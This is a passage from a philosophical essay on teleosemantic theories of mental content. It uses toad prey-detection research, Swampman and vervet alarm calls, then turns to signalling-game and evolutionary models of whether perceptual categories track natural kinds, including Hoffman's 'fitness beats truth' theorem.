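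Papineau defines the consumer's purpose more narrowly. If the lungs fail and too little oxygen circulates, the heart hasn't malfunctioned, so its specific function is to pump. Likewise, a thirsty person's desire has fulfilled its function once water is in the body, even if the stomach is diseased. A belief that guides this desire represents the circumstance in which acting on the belief will get water. Success semantics, which goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1927, explains the content of beliefs similarly but without mentioning evolution. On this view, a belief's truth condition is whatever would make the actions it prompts satisfy the person's desires. Since people act on many beliefs at once, Papineau proposes comparing different sets of beliefs to work out what each belief contributes.

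Shea requires three things of a system, none of which depends on a clean division between producers and consumers. First, the system must produce some outcome in response to a range of inputs and in varying conditions. A plant that closes its flowers when either the temperature or the light changes barely meets this requirement, and one that responds only to temperature doesn't. Second, selection, learning or a contribution to the system's own survival must have stabilised the outcome. Third, the system's inner states must have some relation to the world that the system can exploit, such as a correlation with food or a match in structure like that between a map and a town.

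### The toad and the cardboard stripe

In the early 1960s, the biologist Jörg-Peter Ewert began testing toads by moving black shapes in a circle around them at constant speed, against a white background, and counting how often they turned towards the shapes. A stripe that moved lengthwise, like a worm, attracted the toads. The same stripe did not attract them when it was turned crosswise to its movement. Ewert's laboratory called this the anti-worm, and Valdez and Nishikawa (1997) note that his toads treated it as a threat. Toads respond this way as soon as they have changed from tadpoles, without any experience of catching prey, so the basic response is innate.

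Ewert, in *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads*, also describes recordings from single neurons in freely moving toads. Certain neurons in the optic tectum, a visual region of the midbrain, fired strongly when the worm-like stripe appeared, just before the toad turned or snapped. When the experimenters showed the anti-worm, one of these neurons fired only once or twice and the toad froze. Damage to the neighbouring pretectal thalamus abolished the difference in both the neurons' firing and the toad's behaviour. Electrical stimulation of the layer that contains these neurons made toads perform prey-catching movements with nothing there. The activity of these neurons is therefore a good candidate for R.

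| Rule | What the toad's state represents | Is the toad wrong about the cardboard? | What the cow's state represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neander | A small thing moving lengthwise | No | A certain smell, taste or leaf shape |
| Millikan | Food for toads | Yes | Food for cattle |
| Papineau | Prey within reach | Yes | A plant that will satisfy the cow's present appetite |
| Shea | Probably prey or food | Yes | Whatever about the plants explains why its grazing succeeds |

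Under Neander's rule, the toad represents a visible property rather than nourishment, because its visual system has never responded to nourishment as such, and selection can't have kept a response that toads didn't have. A healthy toad that snaps at cardboard has therefore represented it correctly. But a toad with a damaged thalamus can still be wrong, because it reacts to things of the wrong shape. Frogs with such damage will try to catch the experimenter's hand or even their own legs.

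Healthy toads also make a mistake that fits her account. They snap at the front end of a black stripe on white, but when Ewert used a white stripe on black, they aimed at the back end and usually missed. In both cases they were responding to the place where the scene got darker. If selection kept this response because it located the front of an animal, a toad that aims at the back end has misrepresented where the front is.

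The recordings also support her view that R represents an object rather than an image. When Ewert's group varied the size and distance of a square, cells in the retina responded to how large it appeared from the toad's position, but the neurons in the tectum of a freely moving toad responded to the square's actual size.

On the other three theories, snapping at cardboard is an error, because catching cardboard has never fed a toad. They differ about the beetle with the parasite. Papineau limits the prey-catching system's job to catching prey, so the toad was right about the beetle and unlucky afterwards. Millikan can say the same, but only because the toad can't see the parasite. Success semantics doesn't apply directly, since it concerns beliefs and desires, and Papineau reports evidence that frogs lack a central system in which beliefs serve desires. Frogs use separate visual channels to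 catch prey, avoid obstacles and jump away from threats, and brain damage can remove one of these abilities and leave the others.

Toads stop responding to a shape that keeps coming back, and Wang and Ewert, in *Configurational pattern discrimination in toads*, suggest that this may keep them from repeatedly approaching leaves in the wind. But toads get used to things because they are repeated, so the change in behaviour isn't good evidence that a toad has noticed its mistake in treating leaves as food.

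### Whether any rule gives a kind of animal or plant

The toad's state doesn't represent a zoological kind under any of the four rules. Ewert stresses that the toad's prey category isn't a single sort of thing like the worm, since it includes beetles, woodlice, millipedes and anything else that is narrow and moves in the direction of its long axis. Manolo Martínez thinks that a frog's state does represent a kind, namely whatever property cluster kind explains why being small, dark and moving so often goes with being nutritious. He takes that kind to be flies. This approach is less promising for the toad, because the smallest branch of the evolutionary tree that contains both beetles and earthworms also contains squid and tapeworms.

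Martínez's proposal is more likely to work for the cow. Narrow leaves, a certain taste and a certain speed of digestion occur together in grasses largely because grasses share ancestors. If the cow has a state that responds to ryegrass and cocksfoot but not to clover, the grass family may explain its success. But if the state also responds to sedge, the family explains only part of that success.

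On Millikan's theory, a concept's extension can also be a botanical kind, although her rule makes it food when a simple detector triggers feeding. She thinks selection has given many animals general mechanisms for learning to recognise things of some type, such as individual faces or species. When such a mechanism fixes on one species, the new concept has the function of recognising that species, and the animal's beliefs about the species don't help determine the extension. Cattle might have a mechanism like this for plants. If they do, a cow that ate clover under its learned concept RYEGRASS would be making a mistake, however good the clover was. The way the lambs' aversions spread is only weak evidence of such a mechanism.

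### Red flags and hidden predators

Neander argues that only her sort of content suits the science of vision, because scientists explain how the brain first represents surface features, such as edges and colours, and only then works out what an object is good for. Ewert's research fits this description well. He explains the toad's choices by how a shape's length along its path compares with its length across it, and the explanation would be the same if worms were poisonous. But it wouldn't explain why toads are well fed, which is what Papineau wants content to explain.

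Paul Pietroski tested these intuitions in 1992 with a story about imaginary creatures called kimu. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives one of them a brain state that responds to red and makes it approach red things. Its descendants climb a hill every morning to look at the sunrise, which keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads for that reason alone. Millikan's rule implies that the brain state represents the absence of snorf. Pietroski finds this absurd, since the kimu may never have seen a snorf and would join a crowd of them to get near a red flag. Neander can say that the state represents red.

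Millikan accepts the result. Papineau defends it, and sees nothing odd in saying that the state represents a place free of snorf if all it does is send a kimu uphill away from danger. The story seems absurd, he argues, because readers imagine creatures that could also use their sight of red to find apples or avoid blood. A state with all those uses would represent red even on his theory, because redness is what would make all those actions succeed.

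This is a good reply. If the cow uses one state to find a plant, compare it with others and remember where it grew, the state is less likely to represent food, because the success of those actions doesn't always depend on the plant being good to eat. It may depend on the plant being ryegrass. So even a theory that derives content from success can allow a concept to represent something other than the benefit.

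### False alarms that pay

Vervet monkeys in Kenya have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Robert Seyfarth, Dorothy Cheney and Peter Marler found in 1980 that other vervets respond to these calls by running into trees, looking up or looking down, respectively. Papineau imagines vervets that give the eagle call so readily that clouds and aeroplanes cause most of the calls. He argues that the calls would still mean "eagle".

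Some simple arithmetic shows why calling so often could be worthwhile. Suppose that ignoring a real eagle costs 100 units, a false alarm costs 1, and a call about a real eagle prevents the whole loss. (Ignore the small cost of looking up when the eagle is there.) If the chance of an eagle is p, then:

expected cost of staying silent = 100 × p

expected cost of calling = 1 × (1 − p)

Calling is better when 100p is greater than 1 − p, that is, when p is greater than 1/101, or just under 1%. Suppose the chance of an eagle is 5% when a shadow passes overhead. Over 100 such shadows, monkeys that never called would lose about 500 units and monkeys that always called would lose about 95, although 95 of their 100 calls would be false.

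The best policy is therefore to make calls that are nearly always false. A monkey that called only when an eagle was more likely than not would be right far more often but would do much worse. This is a problem for anyone who thinks a useful state must be true, and equally for anyone who would replace truth with usefulness. Under the best policy, 95 of every 100 calls waste a little effort, and we still need a way to say how they differ from the other five.

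Of the monkeys' hundred calls, only the five made when an eagle was present brought any benefit, because looking up then saved a monkey. If the call meant "eagle, cloud or aeroplane", all hundred calls would be true, so their truth would not distinguish the ones that helped from the rest. Papineau compares the call with sperm, nearly all of which die without fertilising an egg. Their function is still fertilisation, because the rare successes explain why sperm exist.

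One could object that the call means "there is at least a 1% chance of an eagle". On that reading the monkeys were right every time, and the content explains why calling is a good policy. It does less to explain why looking up saved a life on one occasion and was pointless on the next. It also refers to eagles, so an explanation of the call's benefit has to mention them either way. But the explanation doesn't need the biologist's classification of eagles. It could refer to any bird big enough to carry off a monkey, since the monkeys would gain nothing from excluding a large hawk.

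Some false beliefs may be useful because they are false. Papineau considers the idea that most healthy people overestimate their social standing, and that this encourages them to be enterprising. He answers that such a belief has two functions, as an ear lobe might help both with hearing and with losing heat. It keeps up the person's confidence, and it guides her actions. The second function requires the belief to be true. Someone who enters a popularity contest for a $100 prize, believing that everyone admires her, will lose if they don't. This deals with the example, but it means that we can't determine a belief's content from its total usefulness without knowing which of its uses matters.

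### Properties that always occur together

Fodor doubted that selection could fix content at all. In a pond where every fly is a small dark moving thing and every small dark moving thing is a fly, snapping at flies helps frogs exactly as much as snapping at small dark moving things. So biologists can describe the function of the frog's detector either way. But then the detector's content depends on which description we choose, and so does whether a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake.

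Neander and Millikan both have an answer, because properties that always occur together can still play different parts in the explanation. The look of the fly triggered the frog's neurons, and its nutrients kept the frog alive. But they pick different parts, and Fodor's opponents need a reason to prefer one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes the rival view that selection preserved the frog's eye because it located black dots, which happened to be flies. Nothing in the history of frogs refutes this view, since each time a frog snapped, its target was both a fly and a black dot.

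A related difficulty arises even when the properties don't always occur together. Neander gives the example of antelopes whose blood took up more oxygen after a change in its haemoglobin. As a result, they could graze on higher ground, eat better, resist disease and have more young. Each of these effects helped to explain why selection kept the change. In the frog's case, the chain runs from seeing a dark shape to catching a fly, swallowing it, digesting it and reproducing. In 2003 Papineau concluded that the content of the frog's state was indeterminate between several of these stages. He later changed his mind because the prey-catching system, like the heart, has its own job, which it has done once the frog has caught the fly.

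Karl Bergman argued in 2021 that some indeterminacy here is acceptable. He compares it to vagueness, thinks there are good reasons it shouldn't spread to human beliefs, and points out that it would explain why philosophers have never agreed about the frog. This seems right for frogs and toads, because nothing they do depends on which answer we give. But then there may be no answer to whether a toad's concept picks out a kind, a useful group or an appearance.

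### Swampman

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and by chance creates an exact physical copy of him, called Swampman. Swampman goes home, and Davidson's family notices no difference. But Swampman has no evolutionary history and has never learned anything, so on most teleosemantic theories his brain states have no functions. These theories therefore imply that his brain states aren't about anything and can't be mistaken, which strikes many people as plainly false.

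The same story about a cow shows how two versions of the fitness-tracking account differ. Suppose Swampcow eats young sorghum and dies. If the standard is fitness, which depends on present circumstances, we can say that her way of sorting plants served her badly, but if it is selected function, we can't say that the sorting went wrong, because it had no such function.

Papineau answered in 2001 that teleosemantics is a claim about the real world, like the claim that water is H2O. He sees no more reason to worry about Swampman than chemists have to worry about XYZ. He admits that the theory would be false if swamp creatures really existed.

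Peter Schulte objected in 2020 that the comparison with water fails. Water covers 71% of the earth, but what makes it water is its being H2O, because that explains how water behaves. A brain state's history doesn't explain how the state behaves now, since Swampman's brain has no history but works just like Davidson's.

Papineau (2022) replies in *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences* that the essence of a kind explains why its typical properties occur together across its members, and needn't explain how each member comes to have them. Swallows, bats and dragonflies all have sharp senses and can swoop, because selection shaped each of them to catch insects in flight. He thinks representational systems are a kind in the same way. They recognise a thing from various angles, build complex representations from simpler ones, such as those of edges, and adjust through learning. Sophisticated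 eyes have evolved separately dozens of times. Representational systems share the selection pressure that favoured animals whose behaviour suited their circumstances.

This is a reasonable defence of history as part of what representation is, but a weaker argument that we need history to tell a mistake from a correct use. Papineau concedes that history may not add much to our understanding of how representation works today, and he is happy for others to analyse it without history. Bence Nanay and Gualtiero Piccinini have done so, arguing that functions depend wholly or mainly on what contributes to an organism's fitness or goals. Their theories can allow Swampman to make mistakes, although critics object to their notions of function.

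### Concepts that never helped anyone survive

Christopher Peacocke and others have objected that teleosemantic theories may work for FOOD and MATE but not for concepts like QUARK and DEMOCRACY. No one's ancestors survived because they could think about quarks, which are everywhere and so can't have favoured some creatures over others as food and predators did. TOMORROW is also difficult for these theories, since no future day has ever caused a thought. That would refute Neander's rule if she applied it to every concept, but she restricts it to perception.

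The usual reply is that a function can be new. A chameleon's skin has the function of matching the branch the chameleon is on, even if no chameleon has ever been that shade of brown, because selection kept a mechanism for matching whatever background there is. A honeybee's dance can likewise represent a distance and direction that no earlier dance has represented, because selection kept the whole system that relates the direction and length of the dance to the direction and distance of the nectar. Papineau suspects that nobody had thought "old tables make good toothpicks" until he wrote it, but the thought gets its content from the concepts in it and the way people combine concepts.

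Learning can give a concept like TABLE a function without help from genes, because a learner keeps ways of responding that have worked. It is less clear what would have to work for someone to acquire QUARK. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that no other naturalistic theory has explained thoughts about democracy or even carburettors, so this problem isn't unique to teleosemantics. But if all such theories fail here, philosophers might be looking for something that doesn't exist.

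### Doing without determinate reference

In the online discussion that Gualtiero Piccinini started, Frances Egan said that none of the proposed theories picks out content as fine-grained as mental representation seems to require. Any natural relation between a mental state and cows also holds between that state and undetached parts of cows, or brief stages of their lives. W. V. Quine had raised the same difficulty about translating an unknown language, where a word we translate as "rabbit" might mean "undetached rabbit part".

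Ryder answered that selection produced a visual system for tracking objects, not undetached parts of objects, because the best explanation of why it evolved is in terms of objects. Physicists likewise say that protons attract electrons, without worrying about undetached parts of protons. He admitted that this assumes some ways of dividing up the world are more natural than others, but argued that if none were, mental states would have nothing objective to refer to, which would hardly be a flaw in the theory of content. The reply is fair, but it means that a teleosemantic theory can determine what a concept is about only if the world has some natural divisions.

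Egan herself thinks that the scientific theory of a mental process describes what the process computes. Ewert's neurons, for instance, respond to a comparison between two lengths. When a scientist adds that they represent prey, this is a gloss that usefully connects the computation with the toad's ability to feed itself. Another scientist might say "worm-shaped thing" for another purpose, and neither has to be wrong. Dimitri Coelho Mollo defends a related view, content pragmatism. He thinks that brains really do contain representations, but that what we say they represent depends partly on what we want to explain. He denies that this gets rid of representation.

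On these views, the toad's mistake about the cardboard is part of the gloss. A biologist studying how toads stay alive can call it a mistake, but a neuroscientist studying their response to shape need not. Egan can accept the objection that real eagles, not anyone's interests, determine which alarm calls save monkeys. The call makes monkeys look up, which saves them when there is an eagle. This explains the benefit without assuming that the call means anything, and describing the call as true on those occasions is a convenient summary. Papineau's pattern in which truth explains success is therefore weaker evidence for determinate content than it first seems, at least for simple signals.

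Pesonen (2026), in the draft paper *Rethinking mental representation through the epistemology of modeling*, goes further and proposes replacing reference and truth conditions with inference and adequacy for a purpose. Pesonen compares mental representations to scientific models, such as the Lotka–Volterra equations for the numbers of predators and prey. The equations leave out most facts about real animals and are literally false of them, but they let biologists draw useful conclusions. Pesonen thinks people build mental models in a similar way and that a concept of a category is a store of knowledge for building them. Psychologists have found that this knowledge varies between people and between situations, and they hardly ever explain behaviour by assuming that a concept refers to something fixed.

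No one decides what a mental model represents, as scientists can for their own models. Pesonen argues that learning instead selects models that help with the task at hand. People's models agree as far as they do because people have similar bodies and share surroundings, goals and social norms. The standards for using a concept are therefore real, but they are local and don't depend on a list of the world's true categories.

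The proposal works better for judging whole concepts than for judging particular uses of them. A model of fish numbers can be adequate for setting quotas even if much of it is false, but only if its predictions are close enough to the actual numbers. So a concept can be a good tool even if someone uses it to reach a false conclusion. The toad's way of sorting moving shapes is a good tool where most narrow things that move lengthwise are beetles and worms. When Ewert moves a cardboard stripe past the toad, it is wrong if it expects food and right if it expects only a certain shape. We would again need one of the four rules to say which it expects.

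## Do categories shaped by success match the structure of the world?

Selection and learning favour categories that lead to success, but success often depends on what things are really like, so these categories might still match real divisions in the world. Researchers can't easily find out how often this happens by watching animals, because they would need to know which plants are really alike and, separately, how much each one benefits the animal. In a mathematical model, the modeller stipulates both. Simulated creatures can then evolve or learn categories, and the modeller can check whether these group plants by similarity or by benefit.

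### Signalling games

David Lewis introduced signalling games in 1969 to explain how signals can get their meanings by convention. Chance picks a state of the world, a sender observes it and sends a signal, and a receiver who sees only the signal chooses an act. Both players get a payoff if the act suits the state, and neither does otherwise. They don't care which signal goes with which state as long as they coordinate. In models of a single animal, the sender is roughly its senses and the receiver is whatever controls its movements. These roles closely resemble those of producers and consumers in teleosemantics.

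The players can learn to coordinate without understanding anything. Barrett (2007), in *Dynamic Partitioning and the Conventionality of Kinds*, describes a simple way to do this with urns. The sender has an urn for each state, and each urn starts with one ball for each signal. The receiver has an urn for each signal, and each urn starts with one ball for each act. Each player draws a ball at random from the relevant urn and sends the signal or performs the act written on it. After a success, both return their balls and add another of the same type, which makes the successful pairing more likely next time. After a failure, they only return the balls.

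Brian Skyrms showed that with two equally likely states and two signals, players who learn like this always end up signalling perfectly. But in 59% of Barrett's simulations of a larger game, with eight states and eight signals, the players still succeeded less than 80% of the time after a million plays. They did better than chance in all of the simulations.

### When some states are closer than others

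In Lewis's game, an act is either right or wrong for a state, and no state is more like one than another. Gerhard Jäger changed this in 2007 with similarity-maximising games, in which states lie at various distances from one another and an act that nearly suits the state still earns something. There are usually many more states than signals, so the sender has to group them. If each act has the same label as the state it suits best, the payoff is:

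payoff(s, a) = f(distance between s and a), where f falls as the distance grows

expected payoff = sum over all states s of P(s) × payoff(s, a(s))

P(s) is the probability of state s, and a(s) is the act that the receiver chooses on getting the sender's signal for s.

Suppose the sender can see how cold it is, on a scale of 1 to 10 with every value equally likely, and the receiver has to choose one of ten coats, numbered 1 to 10. The payoff is 10 minus the difference between the temperature value and the coat's number. If the sender uses one signal for 1 to 5 and another for 6 to 10, the receiver does best to choose coat 3 for the first signal and coat 8 for the second, and the expected payoff is 8.8. If the sender used one signal for odd values and the other for even values, the highest expected payoff would be only 7.6.

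*Evolving Perceptual Categories* (O'Connor 2014) uses these games to model perception. For any set of acts the receiver might take, the sender does best in each state to use the signal that leads to the nearest act. This divides the states into regions called Voronoi cells, much as a town might assign each house to the nearest school. The cells have no gaps or outlying pieces, because if two states belong to one category, so does every state on the straight line between them.

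To find out whether such categories would evolve, modellers use the replicator dynamics, equations in which strategies that earn more than average become more common. Jäger proved that a population returns after a small disturbance only if its senders' categories are Voronoi cells around the receivers' acts. O'Connor adds that the receivers must also respond as well as they can to the senders, which rules out many of the strategies Jäger allowed. Elliott Wagner found some games in which populations can settle on other categories, but this is less likely when there are many states.

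O'Connor warns against taking this result as support for defenders of natural kinds, even though creatures in the model evolve to group like with like. The distances in the model represent only how similar the payoffs are, so two states that differ in every other way occupy the same point if the same acts work equally well in both. The games therefore show that creatures will group states in which similar acts succeed, whether or not the states are otherwise alike.

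O'Connor rejects both the view that perceptual categories simply record the structure of the world and the view that they have nothing to do with it. Physically similar situations often produce similar payoffs. A leopard 20 feet away, for example, calls for the same response from a vervet monkey as one 21 feet away. But similar payoffs are a less reliable sign of physical similarity. If one escape route works against both leopards and human hunters, vervets may have no reason to distinguish them. Human colour vision follows this pattern. Surfaces that reflect nearly the same mix of wavelengths look the same colour, but so do some surfaces that reflect very different mixes.

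In *Games and Kinds*, O'Connor (2019) applied the same models to words and to the theory that natural kinds are clusters of properties. She argues that words can fail to track clusters in two ways. First, a word can fit the structure of properties and still be partly conventional. For example, if leaves vary evenly in both length and toughness, two words could work equally well whether they divided the leaves by length or by toughness. Second, and more importantly, words help people act successfully, so if success depends on something other than the clusters, words will track that instead. She doubts some cluster theorists' assumption that clusters lead straightforwardly to successful generalisation.

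O'Connor points out that a defender of cluster kinds can fall back on Dupré's promiscuous realism and say that the groups people find useful are real kinds too. But this weakens the claim that concepts pick out natural kinds, just as Ereshefsky and Reydon's broad account does.

### Categories that only look natural

Barrett's models raise a different worry, that a successful set of categories might look natural to its users even if the world contained no such groups. The simplest case has three states, A, B and C, and two signals. The players can succeed at most two times in three, and in Barrett's simulations they always approach this rate. One pair of players may use a single signal for both A and B, while another pair uses a single signal for both A and C. Both pairs do equally well, but neither pair's signals can be translated exactly into the other's.

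To check whether this happens only because there are too few signals, Barrett considers a game in which perfect signalling is possible. There are eight states and three senders, each of whom can send only 0 or 1 and doesn't know what the others are sending. The receiver sees all three signals and chooses one of eight acts. To succeed every time, each sender has to divide the states in half so that the three divisions together single out one state. Players who learned with the simple urns approached perfect signalling in about a third of the simulations. When they added three balls after each success and removed one after each failure, this rose to about 84%.

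Barrett imagines that Wookiees, the furry *Star Wars* aliens, have learned to talk in this way. They say "blue" in states 1, 2, 5 and 8 and "green" in the other four. They divide the same states differently with "hot" and "cold", and again with "odd" and "even". "Blue cold even" means state 2, when it may be wise to take a large umbrella to a picnic. Because their language always works, some Wookiees conclude that colour, temperature and parity are the basic qualities of matter. But the eight states in the model don't fall into any natural groups, and "blue" could have covered a different four.

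Barrett concludes that a successful scientific theory can depend on conventional categories just as a successful language can. To test whether having to make predictions helps science find the real groups better than ordinary language does, he changes the game so that the receiver has to predict the next state. If two states alternate, the players learn to predict perfectly in exactly the way they previously learned to act.

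This is a good argument against inferring natural kinds from success alone. It is weaker against the argument from induction, which concerns categories that let a thinker apply what they learn about one member to others. The Wookiees' word "blue" doesn't do that. The senders have a separate urn for each state and the receiver has one for each combination of signals, so learning what to do in one blue state doesn't help them with the other three. Barrett also accepts that the results might differ if the modeller built natural groups into the states.

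### Five plants and several uses

A small calculation shows how the number of uses a creature has for a category can matter. In it, an animal meets five plants equally often. Each plant has a leaf-shape score, and the scores fall into two clear clusters. The animal can eat a plant or leave it alone, and later it will also be able to use plants for shelter. Leaving a plant alone always has a value of 0.

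| Leaf score | Payoff from eating | Payoff from sheltering |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | +1 | +1 |
| 3 | −2 | +1 |
| 8 | +1 | −1 |
| 9 | +1 | −1 |

The animal has only two labels for plants, and for any given purpose it treats all plants with the same label alike. Suppose it uses plants only for food and sorts them by similarity, with 1, 2 and 3 under one label and 8 and 9 under the other. Eating the first three would gain 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so the animal may as well leave them. Eating the last two gains 2, an average of 0.4 over all five plants. If plant 3 has a label to itself, the animal can leave it and eat the other four, for an average of 4/5, or 0.8. For eating alone, the better sorting puts plant 2 with plant 9 and separates it from plant 3.

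If the animal also needs shelter, sorting by likeness works perfectly for that task. The animal can use the first three plants and avoid the last two, which earns 3/5, or 0.6. Giving plant 3 its own label earns only 0.2, because the animal gains 1 from that plant, but the other label covers two good shelters and two bad ones, which cancel out. Across the two tasks, both ways of sorting earn a total of 1.0.

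A third task with the same payoffs as shelter breaks the tie. Sorting by likeness now earns 1.6 in total, more than any other way of using two labels, while giving plant 3 its own label earns 1.2. So the many uses of a category can together favour a real cluster even if one of them doesn't.

But this result depends on what the uses are. If the third task had carried the same rewards as eating, sorting by likeness would have scored 1.4 and the other sorting 1.8. Many uses favour real clusters only if most of them depend on the properties that cluster together. So a grouping on which many different inquirers converge, as Franklin-Hall proposes, is better evidence of a real cluster than one that serves many versions of the same purpose.

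The result also depends on how many labels the animal has. With three, it can do as well as possible at every task by putting plants 1 and 2 together, 8 and 9 together, and plant 3 by itself. This grouping partly respects the clusters. It never puts plants from different clusters together, but it separates plant 3 from plant 2, although their leaves are nearly the same.

### The "fitness beats truth" theorem

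The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman and his colleagues conclude something much more radical from evolutionary models: that perception is like a computer's desktop, where the icons help people use the machine without resembling anything inside it. Hoffman and Singh (2012) argue that natural selection responds only to fitness, which depends on the organism, its condition and what it is doing as well as on the state of the world. In *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, Prakash, Stephens and colleagues (2017) try to prove that selection generally works against accurate perception.

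They imagine two animals that compete for resources. Both have the same percepts, meaning the states that their senses can produce. Both know how probable each state of the world is, how likely it is to cause each percept, and how much it pays. They differ only in how they choose:

- The Truth animal works out the single most probable cause of each percept, and picks the percept whose most probable cause pays best.
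- The Fitness-only animal works out the average payoff of each percept over all its possible causes, weighted by their probabilities, and picks the percept with the highest average.

The average payoff of percept x is the sum of P(w | x) × f(w) over all states w, where P(w | x) is the probability of w given x and f(w) is the payoff of w.

In their example, three foods are worth 20, 4 and 3, and the best is rare. The first percept most probably comes from the food worth 4, and the second from the food worth 3, so the Truth animal picks the first. But the second percept has a one in five chance of coming from the food worth 20, and the first has only a one in thirteen chance. The second percept's average payoff is (1/5 × 20) + (1/5 × 4) + (3/5 × 3) = 6.6, compared with 5 for the first. Fitness-only animals would therefore drive the Truth animals to extinction.

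According to the theorem, across all possible payoffs and prior probabilities, the chance that Fitness-only strictly dominates Truth is at least (n − 3)/(n − 1), where n is the number of percepts. This minimum is one third for 4 percepts and 98% for 101. For two percepts, the formula gives −1, so the theorem guarantees nothing for very simple creatures. *Further N-Frame networking dynamics of conscious observer-self agents* accepts the theorem as proven and uses *Euglena*, a single-celled organism with a light-sensitive eyespot, as an example of a creature with two percepts.

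The theorem compares two ways of choosing between the same percepts, so we can't use it to predict which percepts or categories will evolve. The Fitness-only animal also uses just as much information about the world as the Truth animal, since it has to know the probability of every state that could have caused a percept. The Truth animal has this information too, but ignores all except the most probable state. Someone who thinks there is a 40% chance of rain, assumes it will stay dry and leaves their umbrella at home isn't more committed to the truth than someone who takes the 40% into account. The example shows that acting on a single best guess can lead to worse results.

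Prakash and colleagues would reply that they gave both animals probabilities about the world only to make the comparison fair. The journal version, *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2021), makes the result conditional on the assumption that perception involves inferences about the objective world, an assumption they reject. But if one way of using such inferences does better than another, that is no reason to think that animals don't make them.

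The 2017 proof of the formula also counts the possible pairings of the two animals' first choices as if all were equally likely, which is doubtful. The animals have the same percepts, probabilities and payoffs, so their choices will often agree. If each percept had only one possible cause, they would always agree, however many percepts there were. The theorem therefore needs an assumption about how ambiguous percepts are before it can give a probability.

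A further assumption is that payoffs need not be connected to the structure of the world. In *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness*, Prakash, Fields and colleagues (2020) examined the related question of whether the orders and symmetries in our experience also exist in the world. They proved that payoffs hardly ever preserve such structures when there are many states and all possible payoff functions are counted. But most of those functions would give a leopard at 20 feet a completely different payoff from one at 21 feet. O'Connor objects that Hoffman's conclusion requires payoffs to have little relation to real structure, and that nothing in the models supports this.

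### Bananas, beetles and frogs

Hoffman's group had also run simulations of competing perceptual categories, which are more relevant here than the theorem. Martínez reconstructs their model in *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth*. An animal sees three pieces of fruit, each with a colour score between 0 (green) and 1. Its senses give each fruit one of four ranked signals, and it picks the fruit with the highest-ranked signal. A set of signals is truth-preserving, in Hoffman's sense, if higher-ranked signals always correspond to higher colour scores.

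If riper fruit is always better, truth-preserving signals are best, and the animal's expected payoff is 0.74. But if the score runs from green through yellow to black, and yellow bananas are the most nutritious, the expected payoff from the best truth-preserving signals is 0.48. Signals that track food value give 0.67, because yellow bananas get the top signal, and some greenish and some blackish bananas share a lower one.

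Much of this gap comes from the rule that the animal must pick the highest-ranked signal, which forces it to choose black bananas over yellow ones. If it could prefer a middle signal, it would need only three signals, one for scores up to 0.3, one for scores from 0.3 to 0.7, and one for scores above 0.7. These signals would keep the colours in order, and the animal would earn about 0.63.

Martínez instead models beetles that choose trees by both smell and bark colour, as some bark beetles do. In his model, the best smell score is 0.2 on dark bark and 0.8 on light bark. The beetle sees the colour separately and combines it with the smell signal when it chooses. Smell signals tuned to what is good on one kind of bark earn 0.40, and signals tuned to both kinds earn 0.44. Truth-preserving signals earn 0.66, because the beetle can pick the lowest signal on dark bark and the highest on light bark.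 They remain better unless the two best smell scores are within about 0.15 of each other.

This is a clear counterexample to the claim that accurate perception survives only if more of a thing is always better for the animal. Martínez accepts for the sake of argument that payoffs often peak at intermediate amounts. Accurate signals still do better in the model because a single sense doesn't provide enough information to determine what is useful. But "truth" in this model means only that the signals keep the smells in order. Edelman (2014), in *Varieties of perceptual truth and their possible evolutionary roots*, had argued that selection should favour this sort of truthful perception, which concerns the relations between things.

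Changing goals can have a similar effect. *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) describes a frog that needs moderately salty water for its eggs. If this were its only need, it could use one percept for both water that is too salty and water that is not salty enough. But if the frog also eats fly larvae, which are most nutritious in fresh water, it needs to tell the two apart when it is hungry. It can't do so if its senses have already grouped them together.

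The argument assumes that perception doesn't adjust to each new goal. Berke and colleagues point out that what people see doesn't change dramatically when they start thinking of a stick as a weapon instead of firewood. They tested the argument with genetic algorithms, in which simulated animals with random perceptual systems forage for resources. The more successful animals leave more offspring, with some mixing and mutation. As the number of independent goals increased, the difference between perceptual systems tuned to usefulness and accurate ones disappeared.

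Defenders of Hoffman's view could say that selection will favour percepts tuned to the average payoff over all goals. Berke and colleagues reply that an animal needs to know what a thing is worth to it at the moment it acts, and an average doesn't provide this. The same problem affects the claim by Prakash and colleagues that their theorem still holds when payoffs change. The Fitness-only animal can adapt to a new payoff because it knows which states of the world might have caused each percept. If it had kept only a record of which percepts were good, it couldn't work out the new averages.

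The mathematician's side of this debate has moved on since those simulations. In 2012, Hoffman and Singh had seen no principled reason why serving more goals should make perception more accurate, and had called for detailed models. Dalla Riva, in *Between Interface and Truth*, a recent preprint, supplies some. It assumes that the animal's percepts stay the same across tasks, while its response to them can vary. For any two states, one calculates how differently the tasks value them:

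separation = average over tasks of (value of the first state − value of the second state)²

Using one percept for both states makes the animal's estimates of value less accurate if the separation is greater than zero, but loses nothing if it is zero. With a single task, this gives Hoffman's result. As tasks are added, the number of distinctions that the best percepts need to preserve can increase but never decrease, although an animal with too few percepts will have to give up some of those distinctions.

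When eating and sheltering are equally common for the five plants, the separation between plants 1 and 2 is 0. Between plants 2 and 3 it is (9 + 0)/2 = 4.5, and between plants 2 and 8 it is (0 + 4)/2 = 2. The animal therefore needs the three labels described above, and more labels would not help.

Dalla Riva calls percepts that preserve these distinctions ecologically veridical, meaning that they are accurate about the differences that matter to the animal and may ignore the rest. This answers Hoffman's claim that perception has no need to reflect the world, but it gives less support to natural kinds. If every pair of states differed in value for some task, an animal with perfect percepts would have a separate one for each state and would group nothing. The work on changing goals is therefore stronger evidence that senses will preserve useful differences than that a concept like GRASS will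 pick out a kind. To form concepts that pick out kinds, a creature also needs a reason to group things, such as a shortage of labels or the need to learn about new plants from familiar ones.

### What the modeller puts in

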